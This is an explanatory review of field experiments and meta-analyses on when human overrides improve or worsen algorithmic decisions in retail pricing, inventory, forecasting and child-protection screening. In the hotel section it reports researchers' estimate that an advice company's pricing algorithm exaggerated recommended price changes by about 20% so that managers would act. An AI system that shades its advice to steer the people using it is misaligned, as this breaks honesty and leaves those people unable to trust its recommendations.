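The company built a tool that flagged poorly selling parts for removal. It forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history. Merchants at head office could keep a flagged part on the shelf, and did so more than half the time.

In a 12-month experiment covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable than those that followed the algorithm.

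The overall loss of 5.77% came entirely from mature and declining products. For growing products, which were new to the market, the merchants' overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. If growing products brought in a tenth of profits, for example, the overrides would have lowered profits on everything else by about 9%. Under the same assumption, the retailer would earn 2.3% more than with the algorithm alone if it allowed overrides only for growing products. It did not test such a rule.

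Merchants probably did better with new products because they had private information about them. A new part has little sales history for an algorithm to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, so the retailer sees few of the early sales. The manufacturers that supply the dealers see those sales and also supply the retailer. Merchants told the researchers that they often discussed demand with these manufacturers. For an older part, the algorithm already had years of sales data from every store, so a merchant's contacts could add little.

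### How Zalando's managers change prices

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, where three of the four researchers worked. A Zalando algorithm forecasts each product's weekly sales in each country at 15 possible discounts. It then picks a discount between 0% and 70% to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Zalando limits how much the algorithm can change a price from week to week and how large a discount it can set.

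Category managers, who each follow one part of the fashion market, can override these prices, but only to lower them. Pricing managers then approve the changes in batches that can include thousands of products, checking the overall level of discounts rather than individual prices. Overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

A category manager may notice that a style is going out of fashion before it appears in the sales data. However, managers always set the same discount for a product in every country, which saves time but ignores differences in demand between countries. Suppose a pair of boots costs Zalando €50 and sells for €100, or €80 with a discount.

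| | Sales at €100 | Profit at €100 | Sales at €80 | Profit at €80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Country A** | 100 | €5,000 | 200 | €6,000 |
| **Country B** | 100 | €5,000 | 120 | €3,600 |

The best policy is to discount the boots only in country A, for a total profit of €11,000. With the same price in both countries, Zalando can earn at most €10,000. A manager who looks mainly at country A would discount the boots in both countries, and Zalando would earn €9,600.

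### Blocking the overrides that looked worst

To limit the risk to the business, the first experiment covered only overrides that Zalando expected to do badly. For each one, the company's forecasting tools predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. Huelden and colleagues ranked the overrides by the difference and kept the bottom half. This left 32,897 products in 12 countries, or 124,923 combinations of product and country.

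The researchers blocked the overrides for a random half of the product groups for 15 days. They kept similar products in the same half to limit the effect of one product's price on another's sales. The category managers did not know about the experiment.

Blocking the overrides raised prices by 0.305 log points, or about 36%. Revenue fell by 60%, but profit rose by 237% (95% confidence interval roughly 180% to 295%). Prices also varied more between countries, which the researchers expected because managers could no longer impose a single discount.

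The percentage is so large partly because these products earned little at the managers' prices. When Huelden and colleagues split the sample by predicted quality, one of the two halves would have made a loss with the overrides in place. Blocking the overrides would have raised profit in both halves, but the gain in money was 58% smaller in the half with better predictions.

### Blocking every override

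The second experiment covered Zalando's whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries. For 13 days, the researchers blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. Managers had changed the price of about 7% of the product-country combinations. The table shows the effects of blocking in both experiments. An asterisk marks estimates that could be due to chance.

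| Products | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment: overrides predicted to do badly** | +36% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| **Second experiment: whole range** | −0.3% | −5.5% | −4%* | −4%* |
| **Second experiment: all products with overrides** | +15% | −39% | −38% | −13%* |
| **Second experiment: worse-ranked half of overrides** | +15% | −27% | −21% | +11%* |
| **Second experiment: better-ranked half of overrides** | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

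Blocking overrides clearly lowered revenue on the products where managers had chosen to override the algorithm, but did not clearly lower it across the whole product range. The average effect on profit was unclear in both groups. For products with overrides, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on profit runs from a fall of about 29% to a rise of 4%.

The clearest profit result is that blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides cut profit by 32%, which means the managers' prices earned about 47% more than the algorithm's. This is good evidence that people can improve on a mature algorithm.

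The worse-ranked half of these overrides is the same kind that the first experiment tested, but blocking them raised profit by only 11%, with a confidence interval from −9% to 30%. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant effect to the smaller sample, but even the top of that interval is far below the first experiment's 237%. In the first experiment, the managers' prices were much further below the algorithm's, and profits at the managers' prices were close to zero. The 237% is therefore a poor guide to what Zalando would gain by blocking such overrides at other times.

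Both experiments were also short. Blocking overrides left Zalando with more unsold stock, and category managers sometimes cut prices because they expect a product to be hard to clear. Two weeks of sales can't show how much of that stock the company later had to sell at a heavy discount.

### Filtering overrides by predicted profit

Huelden and colleagues suggest using the ranking to block the overrides with the worst predictions and allow the rest. Suppose each half of the overrides earns €100 when Zalando allows it. The estimates from the second experiment imply that blocking all the overrides would reduce the total from €200 to about €179, while blocking only the worse-ranked half would raise it to €211. The €11 gain could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that Zalando should keep allowing the better-ranked half.

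Zalando's own forecasts can identify good overrides, and Huelden and colleagues believe this is because the algorithm isn't free to choose every price the forecasts support. Zalando restricts sudden price changes and deep discounts because a forecast for an unusual price may be badly wrong, but managers can go beyond those limits. If the forecast supports a deep discount and a manager who knows the market agrees, the forecast is less likely to be wrong. Some of the managers' value may therefore come from knowing when to make an exception to the company's rules, and the experiments can't separate this from the value of their private information about fashion.

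Zalando has since given its pricing staff a different kind of discretion. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe an algorithm for sales campaigns that chooses each product's discount d to maximise

long-term profit(d) + α × revenue(d)

Staff choose α, the weight on revenue, after seeing how several values would affect profit, revenue and the average discount. They can still intervene by hand, but their main decision is about the company's priorities, which a forecast can't determine.

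In 23 experiments across 12 countries in 2023 and 2024, a new system for setting discounts earned 6% more profit than the old one, in which staff changed an algorithm's discounts by hand. The 95% confidence interval was about 1% to 11%, and revenue did not clearly change. The new system changed both the algorithm and the role of staff, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from removing manual changes. Nearly all the researchers worked at Zalando.

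Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, built a model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer from that person's past prices. Profit rose when salespeople saw their own model's price while preparing a quote, even though the model lacked information that only the salespeople had. The model's main advantage was applying the salesperson's usual pricing policy consistently from day to day.

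### Hotel managers who rarely change prices

Managers with the final say can also cost a company money by doing nothing. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that bought pricing advice from an outside company. The company's algorithm recommended a price for each room type and arrival date, and a hotel manager decided whether to change the current price. Managers changed a given price about once a month, while the algorithm updated its recommendation about four times as often.

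Accepting recommendations took one click, but setting a different price meant opening other screens and typing it in. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time, and 95% of the time when the recommendation had moved by more than 10% of the current price. Larger changes would normally deserve more scrutiny, so the pattern suggests managers were saving effort. Zara, by contrast, tried to get managers to follow its price advice more often, and *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) studies those efforts.

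Garcia and colleagues argue that the hotel managers' reluctance to change prices creates an agency problem. The hotel and the advice company both want higher revenue, but only the manager has to make the effort of changing a price. The company therefore has a reason to exaggerate the changes it recommends. Suppose the best price for a room rises from €100 to €110. A manager might ignore a recommendation of €110 but act on one of €112. The new price would be €2 too high, but still closer to the best price than €100.

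Managers who suspect that the algorithm exaggerates price changes will discount its advice. When managers typed in their own price, a 1% change in the recommendation was associated with a change of only 0.72% in the price they set. Garcia and colleagues used this and other patterns in the managers' behaviour to estimate that the algorithm exaggerated changes by about 20% on average, and by between 5% and 50% at individual hotels. Part of the gap between the 1% and 0.72% changes arises because managers are most likely to set their own price when their private information contradicts the advice.

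They then used their model to estimate what would happen if the algorithm set prices directly, which would remove the reason for exaggerated recommendations. Compared with never changing prices, the managers' decisions reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1% to 2%. Full automation would reduce it by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain would come from changing prices more often, 10% from removing the exaggeration and 10% from processing information without effort.

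These figures come from a model because no hotel in the study tried full automation. They depend on the assumption that managers left prices unchanged because changing them took effort, and not, for example, to avoid annoying regular guests.

The model also suggests that managers could get very precise information about the best price but seldom used it. Private information improves decisions only if someone has time to act on it, and a hotel has many rooms and dates to price. A hotel might do better to automate routine changes and ask the manager about unusual dates, such as a local festival. Some pricing companies already offer a version of this, in which the algorithm changes prices within an agreed range and a person approves anything outside it.

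### Pharmacy managers who raised prices too far

*Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024) analyses an experiment in which a Chinese pharmacy chain let store managers set prices. Head office had previously used statistical tools and past sales to set one price for each drug across all stores. From September to December 2018, managers in ten stores could set the prices of 48 non-prescription drugs within fixed ranges.

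The managers had reasons to do well, since they met customers every day, knew which competitors were nearby and earned commission on their store's revenue. They changed little for two months, then raised the prices of the more expensive drugs by 5.7%, and the number sold fell by 7.5%. Revenue from these drugs also fell significantly, by an estimated 28.7%. That estimate is hard to interpret, because a 5.7% price rise and a 7.5% fall in units sold would together reduce revenue by only about 2%.

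Managers in stores with few competitors raised prices the most and lost the most revenue. They seem to have understood that customers with fewer alternatives would tolerate higher prices, but overestimated how much higher. In stores with many competitors, neither prices nor revenue changed significantly.

The losses were concentrated among managers who had worked for the chain for less than about seven years. Giving pricing power to more experienced managers caused no significant loss, according to Gies Business (2024), the business school of one of the researchers. It also produced no clear gain, despite their local knowledge.

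The researchers suspected that managers focused on the price, which they could see, and neglected its effect on demand, which they had to work out. They tested this online by asking people to set prices for four products. Participants raised prices less when information about demand was already on the screen than when they had to click to see it. The managers had real customers and much more time, so their behavior may have other explanations.

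The field results are weaker evidence than Zalando's because the chain did not randomly assign stores. The researchers compared the 48 drugs with similar drugs in the same stores whose prices head office still controlled, and only 71 combinations of drug and store had a close enough match to include.

### Manual changes to demand forecasts

Companies usually have software forecast demand before they decide how much to order, and a demand planner can then change the forecast. Researchers can compare both forecasts with actual sales, so they don't need an experiment to see which was closer. This avoids the selective labels problem in most cases. One exception occurs when a lower forecast leads a store to stock less and run out, which limits sales and makes the lower forecast look right.

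Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Upward changes were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward changes usually improved it, especially when large.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, an earlier analysis of more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies, found that planners' changes improved average accuracy at three of them. Large changes helped more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. A planner who expects a major customer to cancel an order will usually make a large change. Someone who moves a forecast from 100 to 103 may only be reacting to noise, and the change takes time even if it does little damage to accuracy.

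Optimism could explain the difference between upward and downward changes. Fildes and Goodwin note that planners respond to information from sales and marketing staff, but also to a large error in the previous forecast or a general hope that sales will rise. In the 2025 study, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and planners often responded to irrelevant cues. A statistical correction for the planners' usual bias made their revised forecasts more accurate, so a company may be able to use some of their knowledge while reducing the effect of their optimism.

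Results are largely similar with newer forecasting systems. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied planners who could revise an AI system's forecasts. The data included 30 million daily forecasts for products in individual stores of a large European retailer, according to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*. The planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average, but could improve it for expensive products and for products other than fresh food.

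Researchers disagree about whether people help more when demand is hard to predict. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a 1992 study by Sanders and Ritzman in which experienced warehouse planners beat a statistical forecast for products with highly variable sales but only matched it for stable ones. In a retail field experiment reported in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (2023), Revilla, Saenz and Seifert found that people improved machine-learning forecasts most when uncertainty was low and the forecast was long-range, and least when uncertainty was high and the forecast was short-range. Planners may have an advantage with variable sales only when they know the cause, such as a coming promotion that the software has no record of.

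These studies also measure accuracy rather than profit, so a planner who deliberately forecasts too high to avoid empty shelves may be helping the business even though the change counts as an error.

### Orders for stock

Two field studies measured what happened to the stock. *AI vs. human buyers* describes a trial at Alibaba's online supermarket, where buyers could traditionally ignore an algorithm's advice on how much to reorder. In the trial, the algorithm's orders were final. The trial ran from August 2020 to November 2021, according to Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm*.

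The algorithms did better with products that sold slowly, which buyers had little time to study because each managed up to thousands of items. They also did better during the pandemic disruption. Buyers placed larger orders than the algorithms but still ran out of stock more often, because suppliers took longer to fill large orders when every retailer wanted more. The algorithms included an estimate of these delays. By the end of the study, the algorithms were reordering more than half of the products.

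Buyers kept handling fast-selling products and those with frequent promotions, which require coordination with other departments. They also kept dealing with suppliers, who may share information that no algorithm has. Three of the four researchers worked for Alibaba.

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, randomised whether workers could override an algorithm's restocking decisions. The experiment took place at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines and 553 workers who oversee the algorithm. Workers who could override it freely reduced stock by 1.95% compared with workers who could not, but sales also fell by 1.19%.

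Whether the overrides help the company depends on the cost of holding stock. Suppose a machine holds goods worth 1,000 yuan and sells 3,000 yuan worth a month at a 30% profit margin. The overrides would reduce its stock by about 20 yuan and its monthly profit by about 11 yuan. They would pay off only if holding those 20 yuan of goods cost more than 11 yuan a month, which is unlikely unless much of the food would otherwise spoil.

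## Child-protection screeners and faulty risk scores

Most of the results so far are averages over thousands of decisions, in most of which the algorithm worked as intended. These averages can hide the value of overrides when an algorithm fails badly, for example because a database sends it wrong data. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child-protection hotline used a risk tool that displayed some wrong scores for more than a year. Researchers later worked out the correct scores, so they could check whether staff had followed the wrong ones.

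### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Hotline screeners receive reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator to the family. State law requires an investigation for the most serious allegations, such as sexual abuse. Screeners have discretion over the rest, which mostly concern neglect. An unnecessary investigation can traumatize a family, but failing to investigate may leave a child in danger.

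The county introduced the tool in August 2016. Its first version combined two models trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, and the other whether someone would report the child again. Both used county records, such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of mental health services. Each model scored every child from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score in the family.

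*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A caseworker gathered information about the family, recommended whether to investigate, ran the tool and passed the file to a supervisor, who made the final decision. A removal score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory" flag, which a supervisor could still override.

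The current version of the tool predicts only whether a child will be removed from home, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). For many of the highest and lowest scores, it shows a default decision instead of a number, and supervisors regularly override these defaults. Investigators never see the score, so it can't influence what they find.

### How screeners treated wrong scores

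De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 reports over which screeners had discretion. Some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The researchers compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated later from corrected data. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. Some small differences had ordinary causes, such as new information about which adult was the alleged perpetrator.

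Screeners treated families with the same displayed score differently when that score was between 11 and 15, which they would not have done if they had simply followed the tool.

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Share investigated | Share of those investigated whose case was accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| **Too low** | Almost 60% | More than 50% |
| **Correct or too high** | About 30% | 15% |

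Among families who should have had a mandatory flag, screeners also investigated about the same proportion whatever score the tool displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Screeners were less successful when scores were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Among cases below the highest scores, they treated those with overestimated risk much like those scored correctly.

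In a follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared cases with the same corrected score, type of allegation and screener. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Among investigated cases, the odds of offering services or reopening an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high when the score was too low. The fault was not random and seems to have affected riskier families, whom screeners recognised as riskier.

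Only 41 reports had a mistaken mandatory flag. Screeners seemed more likely to investigate these than similar reports without a flag, though fewer of the investigations led to services. This could be a sign of automation bias, but 41 reports are too few to be sure. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged case, which may also have discouraged overrides.

None of this shows that screeners realised a score was wrong. Someone who never looked at the tool would also have investigated more of the underestimated families, because the correct history was still in the county's records. But screeners did pay some attention to the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved a mandatory flag, up from 58% before. They seem to have combined the score with their own reading of the case, which limited the damage when the score was wrong.

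De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners coped well because they could still see the original records and had learned to make decisions without a score. This protection may weaken as those screeners leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than did those of senior colleagues who had worked without the tool.

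### Racial gaps in investigation rates

Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. After the county sent them better data, they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table shows the newer results. The original gaps were 9 and 20 points.

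| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screeners using the tool** | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| **Tool alone** | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Relying on the tool alone would also have meant investigating more children overall, about 59% compared with 47%, which makes the two gaps harder to compare. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this by holding the overall investigation rate fixed. At that rate, relying on the tool alone would have meant investigating 66% of cases involving Black children and 51% of other cases, a gap of 15 points. Screeners investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

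Cheng and colleagues interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors to find out why. Most thought the tool overrated the risk in families with a long record of contact with public agencies, which Black families are more likely to have. In one case the researchers observed, a family with many earlier reports scored 20. The caseworker wanted to close the case because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. Some caseworkers also allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. Riley (2024) notes in *Overriding (In)justice* that overrides have sometimes had the opposite effect in bail courts.

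A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that decisions are better. An agency that investigated a random half of the children in each racial group would have no gap, but it would miss about half of those in danger. If children in one group face more danger, a higher investigation rate for that group may be justified, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

Stapleton and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and screeners for 46.5%. In the newer data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. They conclude that they can't tell whether the tool or the screeners are more accurate.

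The measure has two deeper problems. First, the screener's decision affects the outcome, because an investigation makes removal more likely. Second, screeners were looking for immediate dangers, such as a home with no food, rather than trying to predict removal within two years, so the measure omits payoffs that mattered to their decisions.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, tried to separate justified from unjustified racial differences in investigation rates. Before the county had the tool, screeners were 9 to 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The overall racial gap shrank by 3.3 points after the county introduced the tool. Unnecessary investigations and missed cases,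 as judged by whether children were later removed from their homes, both became less common for Black and white children.

This is evidence of augmentation only. The gap shrank mainly among high-risk reports, where the tool's default was usually to investigate, so some of the benefit may have come from following that default. Fogliato and colleagues, who studied a shorter period, found no clear change in racial gaps after the tool was introduced. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool.

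### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether a similar tool made children safer. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in Larimer County, Colorado, and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 rating each child's risk of removal from home within two years.

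The score summarised past records and left out the current allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. The tool made no recommendation, and workers didn't have to consult it. They recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The researchers used hospital records to measure harm, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer admissions for injuries, or about 3 fewer per 100 children (p = 0.068). An index combining six types of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Both results are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), so the benefit is plausible but uncertain. The researchers detected no change in removals or repeat reports, though the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect on removals.

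Workers did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports, with no clear increase when they had the tool. Nor did they shift their investigations towards children with high scores. They seemed to choose better among children with similar scores. Children they chose not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards if the team had seen the score, though this result also falls just short of significance. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited in the group with the tool and 6% in the group without it.

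The teams' notes suggest an explanation. When the score was available, workers more often mentioned who had custody, other children in the home and how the new allegation compared with the family's past. By quickly summarizing the family's history, the score may have left them more time to think about the current danger. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have worked as a reminder to consider family history.

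The trial also gives some evidence that workers who saw a score of 20 and still decided against an investigation tended to do so for relatively safe children. Among children who scored 20 but whom workers did not investigate, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm without the tool and only 0.1 above it with the tool (p = 0.070).

The law ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that no child would have come to more harm from not being investigated under this rule. Under realistic assumptions about the benefits of an investigation, workers with the tool still did slightly better, which suggests synergy, but the difference could be due to chance. However, the algorithm was at a disadvantage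 because its designers had left out the current allegation.

### Overrides as insurance

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that technical faults are always a risk, so organisations should design tools that help people notice and correct mistakes. On this view, discretion can be worthwhile if it lets people prevent rare and very harmful failures, even though routine overrides may make average results slightly worse.

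Suppose an algorithm fails seriously in a share f of cases, and people correct a share d of those failures. Each correction prevents harm L, and overrides in ordinary cases do an average net harm of c per case. Discretion is worth keeping if

f × d × L > (1 − f) × c

For example, suppose an agency handles 10,000 cases and its algorithm fails seriously in 100 of them. Staff correct 60 of those failures, but their overrides in the other 9,900 cases add a net 2 mistakes per 100, or 198 in total. Discretion therefore leads to 138 more wrong decisions. But if a serious failure does five times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the corrections prevent as much harm as 300 ordinary mistakes would cause, which outweighs the 198 added. Discretion is worthwhile in this example if a serious failure is more than 3.3 times as bad as an ordinary mistake.

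To test the argument, an organisation needs to measure three things:

- **How often the algorithm fails, and how badly.** The organisation can regularly recalculate past scores from checked data. A short trial may miss a fault that appears for one month every few years, in which case the trial would record the cost of overrides and none of the protection.
- **How often people notice.** Researchers can compare decisions on wrong and correct scores in otherwise similar cases. Deliberately showing wrong scores in live child-protection cases would be unethical, but an agency could do it in training exercises.
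- **What routine overrides cost.** This requires a comparison with the algorithm alone while it is working normally, using the outcomes that staff are trying to improve.

The Allegheny studies partly answer the first two questions. Serious faults were fairly rare. Fogliato and colleagues report that only 10% of cases had scores off by more than five points. Screeners coped well with scores that were too low, but less well with mistaken flags. The harm from their routine overrides is unknown, because the comparison of their accuracy with the tool's reversed when the data improved.

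The second and third quantities also depend on each other. Staff who rarely depart from the algorithm make few harmful overrides, but they may miss more of its failures. A newer screener who follows the score closely might therefore look better than a senior colleague in an ordinary month and worse when the score is faulty.

An organisation should also compare discretion with cheaper safeguards. In Allegheny, wrong scores appeared from August 2016 until December 2017, even though screeners made corrections in individual cases. An automatic check for families whose recorded history had suddenly dropped to zero might have caught the fault sooner. The agency would still depend on screeners for facts that were never in the database, such as a new allegation.

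## What the meta-analyses of human-AI combinations find

In most field studies of hiring, lending and medicine, researchers can't tell how the algorithm would have done alone. This is easier in laboratory experiments, where researchers know the right answer to each case and can run the algorithm on all of them. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many experiments, on people working with AI, and in October 2026 they released an update on generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images).

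### How a meta-analysis combines experiments

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as the share of images a person labels correctly or the error in a predicted house price. To put the results on one scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group differ. Hedges' g also corrects for a slight exaggeration in small samples:

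g = (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s × [1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation within the groups, and N is the total number of participants. Suppose 20 people working alone average 70 and 20 people working with an AI average 76, with a standard deviation of 12 in both groups. The difference is half a standard deviation. The correction factor is 1 − 3/151, or 0.98, so g is 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

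A meta-analysis then averages the experiments. Suppose a second experiment, with 200 people in each group, yields a g of −0.10. If the true effect were the same in both, the larger experiment should get about ten times the weight, and the average would be −0.05. But if AI helps more in some settings than in others, the small experiment provides evidence about a setting the large one didn't cover. A random-effects model therefore makes the weights more equal. If true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.7, the small experiment gets 46% of the weight and the average becomes 0.17. Both meta-analyses use a model of this kind, with an adjustment for experiments that supply several results from the same participants.

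The size of g depends partly on how long the task is. In the 2024 data, some experiments measured accuracy on 500 images and others on as few as 15. Suppose an AI raises everyone's accuracy by 5 percentage points from an average of 75%, and people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 500 images each, g would be about 0.9. With 15 images each, chance would spread the scores more widely and g would be about 0.4, even though the AI helped just as much.

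### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

For the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported how well people and AI did alone and together. These papers, from January 2020 to June 2023, described 106 experiments with 370 results. The table shows the average g for the combination against each benchmark. An asterisk marks an estimate that could be due to chance.

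| Combination compared with | All results (370) | AI better alone (249) | People better alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People alone** | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| **AI alone** | 0.30* | −0.53 | 2.20 |
| **Better of the two** | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |

In the last two columns, the bottom row repeats a comparison from one of the rows above, and the small differences come from the statistical model.

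The experiments therefore show augmentation but no synergy on average. The 95% confidence interval is 0.53 to 0.74 for the comparison with people alone, and −0.39 to −0.07 for the comparison with the better of the two. The middle row shows what people added to the AI. Involving people improved performance a great deal where they were better than the AI, but lowered it by about half a standard deviation where the AI was better.

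The g in the bottom row can be negative even when AI advice helped people, because it compares the combination with the better of the human alone and the AI alone. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, AI advice made people much more accurate, but the AI alone did better still. Across all 370 results, the combination did better than the weaker of the two by 1.14 standard deviations, so it was usually much closer to the stronger performer than to the weaker one.

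An organisation that doesn't know whether its staff or its algorithm performs better might therefore benefit from combining them. Based on the averages, the stronger performer is about 1.37 standard deviations above the weaker one. Compared with using the stronger performer alone, picking one at random would lower performance by about 0.69 standard deviations on average, while combining them would lower it by only 0.23. By this rough calculation, the organisation would need to be at least 83% sure which was better to justify relying on that one alone.

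### Which combinations did well

The fake-review experiment fits the pattern in the table. Involving people lowered accuracy on fake reviews, where the AI outperformed people, but raised it on bird images, where people did better. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the difference to skill at a task also helping people judge when to trust the AI.

A simpler possible explanation is that people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and sticking with their own answers does less harm when those answers are usually right. Suppose a person and an AI are both right in 600 of 1,000 cases, both wrong in 100, and disagree in 300. Suppose also that when they disagree, the person switches to the AI's answer half the time if the AI is right and a fifth of the time if it is wrong.

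- If the AI is right in 200 of the disagreements, it scores 800 alone, and the two together score 780.
- If the person is right in 200 of them, the person scores 800 alone, and the two together score 810.

The person is equally good at telling when the AI is wrong in both examples, but only the second produces synergy.

The combinations also did significantly worse, in the statistical sense, on decision tasks than on creation tasks. The average g against the better performer was −0.27 for decisions, in which participants chose from a set of options or gave a number, and 0.19 for creating something open-ended, such as a text. The gain for creation rests on only 34 results, so it could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person can supply the idea for a text or picture while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and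 the AI each did the whole task.

Results were among the worst for the tasks most like credit and bail scoring. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.59 when the AI was a simple statistical model, but there was almost no difference when it used deep learning. The loss was 1.08 on tasks that used only numerical data, though this figure is based on 24 results. These categories overlap, so the losses may simply reflect tasks in which a formula easily beats people.

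Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference. Dividing the work between people and AI looked more promising, but only three experiments tested it. In one, an AI estimated which images it would classify better than a person, classified those, and sent the rest to people. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, physical therapists corrected the features an AI used to assess patients, and together they reached 93%, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists alone. In the third, people who edited an AI's summaries produced worse ones than people who wrote their own.

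### An update carried out by AI agents

Meta-analyses quickly go out of date, so Vaccaro and colleagues built a system of AI agents that repeats the whole process as new papers appear. It began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and 12 earlier reviews. The agents then followed citations to and from each paper they included, which brought the total to 15,495 records. GPT-6.1 Sol screened the abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra read those papers, included 420 and extracted 1,955 results.

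Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different company, then checked a random sample of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and the full-text mismatches occurred only because it couldn't access the papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but a clean sample of 30 is still compatible with errors in up to about 10% of papers. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability.

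People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The second estimate uses only 54 of the 451 experiments because the others didn't test the AI alone. Excluding eight experiments with unusual results reduced this gap to 0.20, which was still statistically significant.

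The two averages come from mostly different experiments, so they can't be combined as the 2024 figures can. The estimated gain over people alone may also be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, as they did in the 2024 data, possibly because small experiments with disappointing results are less likely to be published. The comparison with the better performer showed no clear sign of this problem.

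In the earlier data, the average g against the better performer rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023, a possible sign of progress. The update does not show that trend continuing, though it covers different tasks and a different kind of AI.

In the update, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with more synergy (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because they examined many factors without correcting for multiple comparisons and because experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

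### From laboratory averages to real decisions

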